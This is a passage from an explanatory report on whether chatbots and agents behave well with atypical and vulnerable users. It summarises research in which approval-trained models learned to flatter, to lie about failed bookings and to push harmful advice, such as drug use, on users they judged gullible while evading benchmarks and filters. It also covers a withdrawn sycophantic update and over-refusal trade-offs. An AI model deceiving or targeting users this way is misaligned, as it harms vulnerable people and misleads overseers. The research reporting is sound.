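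The researchers also had 36 people hold 239 conversations with the two kinds of agent. The agent trained on the mixture succeeded in 36.4% of conversations, compared with 29.5% for the agent trained only on standard customers. The researchers report this as a 23% relative improvement, but the difference of 6.9 points has a standard error of about 6 points even if every conversation is treated as independent, so it could easily be due to chance. The agent trained on the mixture also took unwanted actions in fewer conversations (10.2%, compared with 18.6%). This result is more promising but still uncertain.

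These people did not behave entirely naturally, because cards on the screen could suggest one cooperative and one resistant way to respond after the agent's replies. The participants probably caused more trouble than ordinary customers would, so the experiment is a better test of whether gains with difficult simulated customers carry over to difficult people than of whether they carry over to everyone.

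Shim and colleagues found that small models trained only on cooperative customers improved much less with difficult customers than with cooperative ones. This suggests that developers who want an agent to cope with difficult people should include some in its training, but it doesn't show whether the agent would then also cope better with other problems, such as a tool that returns an error.

### Choosing an agent by its difficult customers

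The TraitBasis results give some support to the claim that performance with atypical users predicts general robustness. On average, GLM-4.5's performance dropped the least and GPT-5's the most with each of the four kinds of customer. GPT-4o had the smallest drop for every trait in the airline domain, and GLM-4.5 had the smallest for every trait in retail. So an agent's drop with impatient customers seems to predict its drop with confused ones fairly well in the same domain.

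Part of this agreement could be an artefact, because all four losses are measured against the same score with ordinary customers. Suppose an agent's true success rate is 60% with ordinary customers and 50% with both impatient and confused ones. If it scores 66% with ordinary customers in a lucky run, both losses will look like 24% instead of 17%. An unlucky run would shrink both. The losses would then agree across agents even if the agents' real weaknesses were unrelated. The four traits also overlap, since the same small model plays all the customers and any of the traits can make a customer slow to give a clear answer.

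The agreement is weaker across different kinds of tasks. GLM-4.5 lost only 2% of its success on retail tasks, the least of the four agents, but 13% on airline tasks, more than twice as much as GPT-4o. AgentPerturb likewise found that an agent's losses on one set of tasks barely predicted its losses on another. Since the effect of impatient users on an agent varies this much between retail and airline tasks, it is unlikely to predict how well the agent handles problems unrelated to the user.

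The ranking of current agents also changes as a conversation goes on. In *UserSWE*, Wu, Luo and colleagues (2026) tested eleven coding agents on 72 bug-fixing tasks with a simulated developer whose manner changes from one message to the next. The developer may describe the bug vaguely or blame the wrong part of the program, in patterns taken from 20,859 real sessions. Claude Fable 5.1 solved the most tasks after one message (31.9%), but GPT-6-Astra had solved the most by the eighth (81.9%), and Claude Opus 5 led at most points in between.

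A company that chose an agent by its first answer could therefore miss the one that does best in a long conversation. This comparison doesn't isolate the effect of a difficult user, because later messages also bring new information.

The direct test proposed earlier for speech recognisers, of whether performance on atypical users predicts general robustness, would also work for agents. The atypical users would be confused or impatient people, and the unrelated change would be broken tools or unfamiliar company rules. Simulated customers could make the test affordable if researchers first checked on a smaller set of tasks that the agents rank in the same order with real people. Researchers should also run the ordinary conversations twice and use a different run to adjust each score, because one lucky run used for both could make two unrelated weaknesses look connected.

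## Whether good behaviour holds for unusual and vulnerable users

Most of the failures described so far are failures of capability. But when a chatbot tells a gambler to keep playing, it usually could have given good advice, so the failure is one of alignment. A more capable chatbot might only encourage him more persuasively.

There are two hypotheses about what such a failure implies about the chatbot's behaviour with other people. One is that the model has a general tendency, such as agreeing with whatever the user says. Agreeing does little harm when someone is proud of a cake recipe, but a great deal when someone believes the neighbours are reading his thoughts. If so, the bad answer to the second person is evidence of a fault present in every conversation.

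The other hypothesis is that the model has learned to treat different kinds of user differently, like the models that gave worse answers to people described as non-native speakers. Its behaviour with one kind of user would then be weak evidence of how it behaves with the rest, and we could not infer much about its behaviour with that kind of user from good average behaviour.

The hypotheses differ on what would happen if a developer corrected the model using only conversations with delusional users. If the model has a general tendency to agree, it should also become less agreeable with people who want praise for their recipes. If it has learned to distinguish between users, it could keep praising the recipes as much as before.

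### Training a chatbot on approval

Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, showed how a model can learn such a distinction. They started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small open model that already had safety training, and repeated four steps:

1. The model replies to many simulated users.
2. A second language model plays the users and rates the replies from 1 to 10.
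3. The best-rated sixteenth of the conversations count as a thumbs-up, and the worst-rated sixteenth as a thumbs-down.
4. Training makes replies like the approved ones more likely and replies like the disapproved ones less likely.

Training a chatbot on user approval can teach it harmful behaviour even if no step rewards harm directly, because some users approve of harmful replies. Williams and colleagues call a user "gameable" if a model can win their approval by harmful means. When every simulated user was gameable, harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds of training. In one setting, the chatbot tried to book a ticket, but the booking tool failed and the user could not see the error. Users rated the chatbot poorly when it mentioned the error, so it learned to tell them that the booking had gone through.

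Real users are unlikely to all be gameable, especially in conversations about personal problems, where many people value hard truths. Williams and colleagues therefore reduced the share of gameable users in these conversations to as little as 2%. The model saw notes on each user, which described the gameable ones as gullible or too dependent on the chatbot and the others as independent. It learned to encourage harmful habits in the gameable users and kept giving the others appropriate advice.

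In one comparison, a model trained with 10% gameable users talks to a restaurant owner who has been off methamphetamine for three days and wonders whether to take a little to get through his shifts. The notes about him differ only in his character traits. The model tells him to take the drug if the notes describe him as overly dependent on the chatbot's guidance, but suggests exercise or meditation if they describe him as open to other ways of managing stress. When asked in general whether recommending drug use is ever excusable, the same model answered that it never is.

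The model can learn to target gameable users even when the notes don't mention gullibility. In another experiment, half the users were gameable, and the only difference in the notes was that gameable users liked red and the others liked blue. The model learned to target people who liked red, and did so faster than it had learned to target gullible people.

### Why rare victims make a model more selective

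A little arithmetic shows why this training favours targeting. Suppose that encouraging a bad habit raises a gameable user's rating by 4 points and lowers anyone else's by 6. If p is the probability that the user is gameable, given what the model can see, encouragement raises the expected rating only when:

4 × p > 6 × (1 − p)

This means p must exceed 60%. If half of all users are gameable, a clue that is 1.5 times as common among gameable users as among others is enough to reach 60%. If only 2% are gameable, the clue has to be about 74 times as common. So the rarer gameable users are, the stronger the evidence must be before harm benefits the model, and the less often the model should harm other users by mistake.

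Williams and colleagues tested a model that had only weak clues about which users were gameable. They gave gameable and other users identical opening messages, so the model could tell them apart only from the rest of the conversation. It behaved harmfully in 75% of conversations with gameable users and 20% of conversations with the others. Half of the users were gameable, and Williams and colleagues expect the rates to depend on that share. By the arithmetic above, the 20% should shrink as gameable users become rarer.

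The experiment also partly supports the hypothesis of a general tendency. When all users were gameable, harmful behaviour learned on one topic consistently spread to related topics, and sometimes to quite different tasks. For example, a model that had learned to nudge undecided users towards risky choices also lied about failed bookings, which it had never been trained to do. Both hypotheses can therefore be true of the same training method, because a fault can become general if it is rewarded with every user, but can stay confined to recognisable users if it is rewarded only with them.

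All the users were simulated, and the main model was small. However, Gemma 2 models with up to 27 billion parameters also learned harmful behaviour when trained this way. Some details were artificial, such as a booking tool that never worked. The experiment shows that targeting can arise from an ordinary kind of training, but does not establish how often it does.

### How little an average reveals

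Suppose the model harms every gameable user and nobody else. If 2% of users are gameable, a safety score averaged over all users falls from 100% to 98%. A second model that gives harmful advice at random, in one of every 50 conversations, gets the same score, so the average doesn't show whether everyone faces a small risk or a few users face near-certain harm.

Reading conversations would help, but only with a large enough sample. A tester who reads 100 random conversations has a 13% chance of finding none with a gameable user. To have a 95% chance of finding at least one, the tester would need to read 149. The tester would still have to notice what that conversation had in common with other bad ones.

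Both calculations assume that the test conversations come from the people who use the chatbot. Standard benchmarks use fixed sets of prompts, which may contain none of the clues that trigger the harm. Williams and colleagues ran their models on one test of toxic language and two tests of sycophancy, which Anthropic describes as telling users what they want to hear instead of what is true and helpful. Training on approval often made no difference to the scores, even when every user in training was gameable. With 2% gameable users, the scores were the same as before training.

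### Remedies that fell short

Williams and colleagues tried mixing ordinary safety training into every round. Even when safety examples made up 75% of the data, harmful behaviour in the conversations about personal problems fell only a little. But the models scored better on the benchmarks, so a developer relying on those scores would have thought the remedy was working.

They also had GPT-4o-mini check the conversations and remove harmful ones before training. This often reduced the harm, and for personal problems and political questions GPT-4o-mini removed most of the bad examples. But the model could still learn to be harmful from the borderline cases that remained. In the booking task, filtering stopped the model from lying about the ticket, but the model learned to talk people out of booking instead, for instance by raising doubts about the weather at their destination. GPT-4o-mini let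 many of these conversations through, even though it could see the failed booking and had explicit instructions that hiding errors from the user was deception.

None of the three variations on the filter was clearly best. They included a finer scale of harm and using rejected conversations as examples of what not to do. All of these remedies depend on recognising harm in a single conversation, so they could miss a chatbot that advises against a trip to New York only after the booking tool has failed, because the advice looks harmless on its own.

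### The withdrawn ChatGPT update

A related problem occurred in a real product in April 2025, when an OpenAI update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's main model, made it noticeably more sycophantic. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the model validated users' doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse, as well as flattering them. OpenAI finished releasing the update on 25 April and began withdrawing it three days later.

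The update combined several changes, including a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI's early assessment was that these changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. OpenAI had also seen cases in which ChatGPT's memory of earlier conversations made sycophancy worse, though it had no evidence of a broad effect. In the experiment by Williams and colleagues, the model similarly used stored notes on the user to tell what would please them.

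The update had done well on OpenAI's standard tests, and the small group of users who tried it liked it. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour felt slightly off. OpenAI had no test for sycophancy in its release process, and it trusted the users' ratings over the testers' impressions. Flattery tends to raise ratings, which made them a particularly bad check for sycophancy.

This looks like a general tendency, since the change was obvious across ordinary conversations within days. Testing the update on people in distress might have exposed the fault before release, because uncritical agreement is easier to recognise as a fault when the user is in danger. But testing on typical users would have exposed it too if anyone had measured flattery. The choice of measure mattered at least as much as the choice of users, as it did with the sentences that Whisper invented. Some targeting of certain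 users can't be ruled out, because OpenAI published no breakdown by type of user.

### How many people are in crisis

In October 2025, OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimated how often users show signs of serious trouble.

| Possible sign | Users in a given week | Messages |
|---|---|---|
| Psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 0.01% |
| Suicidal thoughts or plans | 0.15% | 0.05% |
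| Heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 0.03% |

The 0.15% figure for suicide counts only explicit signs of planning or intent, while the share of messages also counts less explicit ones. Some people appear in more than one row. OpenAI warns that the estimates may change a lot, because when events are this rare, even an accurate detector can produce more false alarms than correct ones.

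These figures imply that about 700 of every million weekly users show possible signs of psychosis or mania, and 1,500 show signs of suicidal planning. A large chatbot therefore has many such users, but they barely affect an average. If ChatGPT answered every message with signs of psychosis or mania badly, the share of good answers over all messages would fall by only 0.01 percentage points. A random sample would need about a million messages to include 100 such messages.

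Developers therefore have to look for these conversations deliberately. OpenAI tests its models on examples chosen because they are likely to produce bad answers. On its test of more than 1,000 conversations related to psychosis, mania and similar problems, the August 2025 version of GPT-5 gave acceptable answers 27% of the time, compared with 92% for the October version.

The true improvement is probably smaller than the rise from 27% to 92%. OpenAI built the test around cases that its existing models handled badly, and a new model would tend to do better on those even if it were no better overall. Other speech recognisers likewise looked good on the recordings that Whisper had failed on. When clinicians compared answers to similarly hard conversations, they found 39% fewer undesirable answers from the new model than from GPT-4o, which is still a large gain. The clinicians agreed with each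 other only 71% to 77% of the time across the three areas in the table, so whether some answers are undesirable remains disputed.

Tests that use delusional conversations also need a comparison. A person who believes that aircraft are stealing his thoughts may be both delusional and terrified, and either could cause a bad answer. Developers could pair each such conversation with one in which the user is equally distressed about something real, such as an eviction. If the model helps the second user but not the first, it failed because it went along with the delusion rather than because it missed the distress.

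### Did the repair reach everyone?

OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) allows a rough check of whether the October update changed behaviour in unrelated areas. The table gives the percentage of answers that did not break OpenAI's policies in seven of the 13 areas tested.

| Area | August version | October version |
|---|---|---|
| Mental health | 27.3% | 92.6% |
| Emotional reliance | 50.7% | 97.6% |
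| Intent to self-harm | 87.4% | 93.3% |
| Exploitative sexual content | 78.5% | 91.0% |
| Non-violent crime | 72.0% | 80.0% |
| Threatening hate | 78.0% | 79.1% |
| Extremism | 93.3% | 92.5% |

Outside mental health, emotional reliance and the two self-harm tests, scores rose in eight of the nine remaining areas, with an average gain of 5 points across all nine. The model also became slightly better at resisting attempts to trick it into breaking the rules. We would expect both results if better behaviour with vulnerable users had strengthened a general tendency to behave well.

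There are at least two other explanations. OpenAI may have made further safety changes between August and October, and it built all of these tests from difficult cases, which gave any new version an advantage. A model that became more cautious would also score higher in every row. The addendum doesn't measure flattery or how often the model refused harmless requests, so we can't tell from it whether people asking about recipes got better answers, worse ones or the same. Factual reliability, which matters to all users, got slightly worse. On SimpleQA, a set of about 4,000 factual questions, accuracy fell from 46% to 44% and the rate of invented answers rose from 49% to 52%.

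Another of OpenAI's fixes covers only some users by design. Axios' *OpenAI to safeguard ChatGPT for teens and people in crisis* (2025) reported that the company began sending some conversations with signs of acute distress to a reasoning model, which applied its safety guidelines more consistently. This may well protect people, but a distressed user and a cheerful one can then be talking to different models, and testing one model gives no direct evidence about the other. A person whose distress the detector misses stays with the ordinary model.

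### Long conversations about suicide

Anthropic's recent reports contain the most detailed public results on suicidal users. In 2026, Anthropic tested Claude Fable 5.1 and four other models on single messages and in long conversations with a simulated user who gradually steers the model towards harm. The last column shows results when the models also had the standing instructions that Anthropic gives them on claude.ai, its consumer service. Each figure is the percentage of cases in which a model behaved acceptably on suicide and self-harm.

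| Model | Single messages | Long conversations | Long conversations, claude.ai |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 99.3% | 60% | 94% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 99.3% | 69% | 90% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 98.8% | 63% | 90% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 99.3% | 58% | 100% |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 99.7% | 54% | not offered |

Testing only single messages would have made the problem look nearly solved. Part of the drop arises because a long conversation gives the model more chances to fail, and one bad reply is enough to fail the whole conversation. But if each reply independently had a 99.3% chance of being acceptable, the chance of a flawless conversation would fall to 60% only after about 73 replies. Unless the conversations were that long, either the model became less reliable as they went on or the simulated users were harder to handle than the single messages. Anthropic's reviewers noticed that Fable 5.1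 sometimes relaxed a limit it had already set, which fits the first explanation.

They also found that it sometimes implied that self-harm works as a way of coping, or validated a user's fears about seeking help, though always in answers that discouraged self-harm and pointed the user to human support. This is a mild form of agreeing with the user on a subject where agreement is dangerous. Anthropic added an instruction on claude.ai not to describe self-harm as effective, even when the user says it is, and reports that this partly solved the problem.

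The instructions on claude.ai seem to have caused few problems for other users. Fable 5.1 refused 0.34% of harmless requests on sensitive subjects (about one in 300) with the instructions and none without them. However, good behaviour on claude.ai depends partly on these instructions, and people using other companies' products built on the same model get this protection only if those companies write similar ones.

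A model's behaviour with suicidal users does not closely follow its behaviour in other situations. Anthropic reported in June 2026 that Mythos 5 and Fable 5 performed much like earlier models on its safety tests overall, but were worse in some ways at discussing suicide and self-harm. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 reports mental-health results comparable to Opus 5's, but better behaviour in conversations about biological weapons and worse behaviour in those about surveillance.

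The five models in the table were also tested in long conversations about child safety. Mythos 5 did best on child safety (89%) and worst on suicide (54%), while Opus 5 did best on suicide (69%) and second-worst on child safety (86%). If good behaviour were one general quality, the models should rank similarly on both topics. The different rankings are weak evidence that it isn't, because the margins of error are as wide as 14 points and all five models come from one company.

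Reducing flattery may make a model more discouraging. Anthropic found that Claude Sonnet 5 was markedly less sycophantic than Sonnet 4.6, but slightly more often discouraging, dismissive or moralising. This change affects ordinary users, who may be lectured more often. Anthropic does not say that work on distressed users caused it, so it is only weak evidence that improving answers to them could make answers to other people worse. A direct test would train a copy of a model only on better answers to people in crisis, then compare it with the original for flattery and needless refusals on everyday requests.

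Good results in widely spoken languages may also fail to carry over to languages that are rare in the training data. Anthropic's single-message tests cover seven languages, all of them widely spoken.

### How averaging ratings hides a minority

A model can also serve unusual users badly because too few of them took part in its training. Developers commonly ask people to compare two answers, then train a reward model to predict their choices. The reward model gives each answer a score, and the usual formula is:

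P(a rater prefers A to B) = 1 / (1 + e^(score of B − score of A))

Suppose 90% of raters always prefer a brisk answer, A, and 10% always prefer a slow, step-by-step one, B, perhaps because they have trouble with memory. The formula fits the pooled choices if A scores 2.2 points higher than B. But it models the raters as identical, each choosing A nine times out of ten, so it treats the 10%'s consistent preference for B as random noise.

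The next stage of training can shrink the minority's influence further. Developers usually train the chatbot to give high-scoring answers without moving too far from its earlier behaviour. At its optimum, the standard method multiplies the earlier probability of each answer by e^(score/β), where a smaller β allows larger changes. If A and B were equally likely before, the chatbot gives B 10% of the time when β is 1, which matches the one rater in ten who preferred it, but only 1.2% of the time when β is 0.5.

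Pooling can also hide how strong people's preferences are. Suppose the 90% majority chooses A 60% of the time, while the 10% minority chooses B 99% of the time. The pooled share for A is 0.9 × 60% + 0.1 × 1%, or about 54%, so A wins. But on the formula's scale, A is worth 0.4 points more than B to each person in the majority and 4.6 points less to each person in the minority. The average over everyone is about −0.1, so B would be the better choice for the population as a whole.

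Differences between users cause problems when the chatbot can't detect them. For example, "table the budget" means to put it up for discussion in British English but to postpone discussing it in American English, and the phrase alone doesn't show which the user means. The problem goes away if the chatbot can tell who is asking, since a reward model can learn, for instance, that step-by-step answers suit people who ask for them.

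### Training for the least satisfied group

Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues proposed an early remedy, MaxMin-RLHF, in 2024. It sorts raters into groups by the choices they tend to share and trains a separate reward model for each. It then trains the chatbot to raise the average reward of whichever group is worst off. This improved results by more than 16% on average over training on a single reward model, and by over 33% for minority groups, with no loss for the majority.

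Serving the minority better left the majority no worse off, but that result depends on what the groups wanted. In one experiment, the majority liked film reviews with a positive tone and the minority liked short ones. A review can easily be both, so a single model could please everyone once its training took both groups into account. If the minority had wanted negative reviews, any gain for them would have made the reviews worse for the majority.

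Ramesh, Hu and colleagues introduced group robust preference optimisation in 2024. It applies group distributionally robust optimisation to people's preferences without using a reward model. On survey answers from different countries, it improved results for the worst-served groups and narrowed the gaps between groups.

Both methods depend on the ratings containing the minority's preferences, but ratings can miss these when the answers being compared are too similar. For *Cultivating Pluralism in Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025), Zhang, Milli and colleagues surveyed 15,000 people in five countries and found that their preferences varied much more than the answers of 21 leading language models. If a rater wants a slow answer but has to choose between two brisk ones, the choice can't show that preference. Asking models for deliberately different answers made it much easier for training methods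 to learn what different people preferred. Reweighting groups after collecting the ratings would not have had the same effect, because the ratings didn't contain those preferences.

These methods also conflict with the experiment on approval. Gameable users rate a chatbot poorly when it gives them sound advice, so their ratings make them look like a badly served minority. A method that raises the satisfaction of the least satisfied group would push the chatbot towards encouraging their gambling or drug use. The same method would help people with memory trouble who want slower answers, and the ratings alone don't distinguish the two groups.

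Somebody therefore has to decide which preferences the chatbot should satisfy. For people in crisis, OpenAI had clinicians write ideal answers and judge the model's replies, which avoids relying on approval from a person who may be delusional. For most other minorities, letting experts overrule what people say they want would be condescending. A possible compromise is to ask users again some weeks later. A gambler who enjoyed the encouragement may have changed their mind by then, but somebody who wanted slower answers probably won't have.
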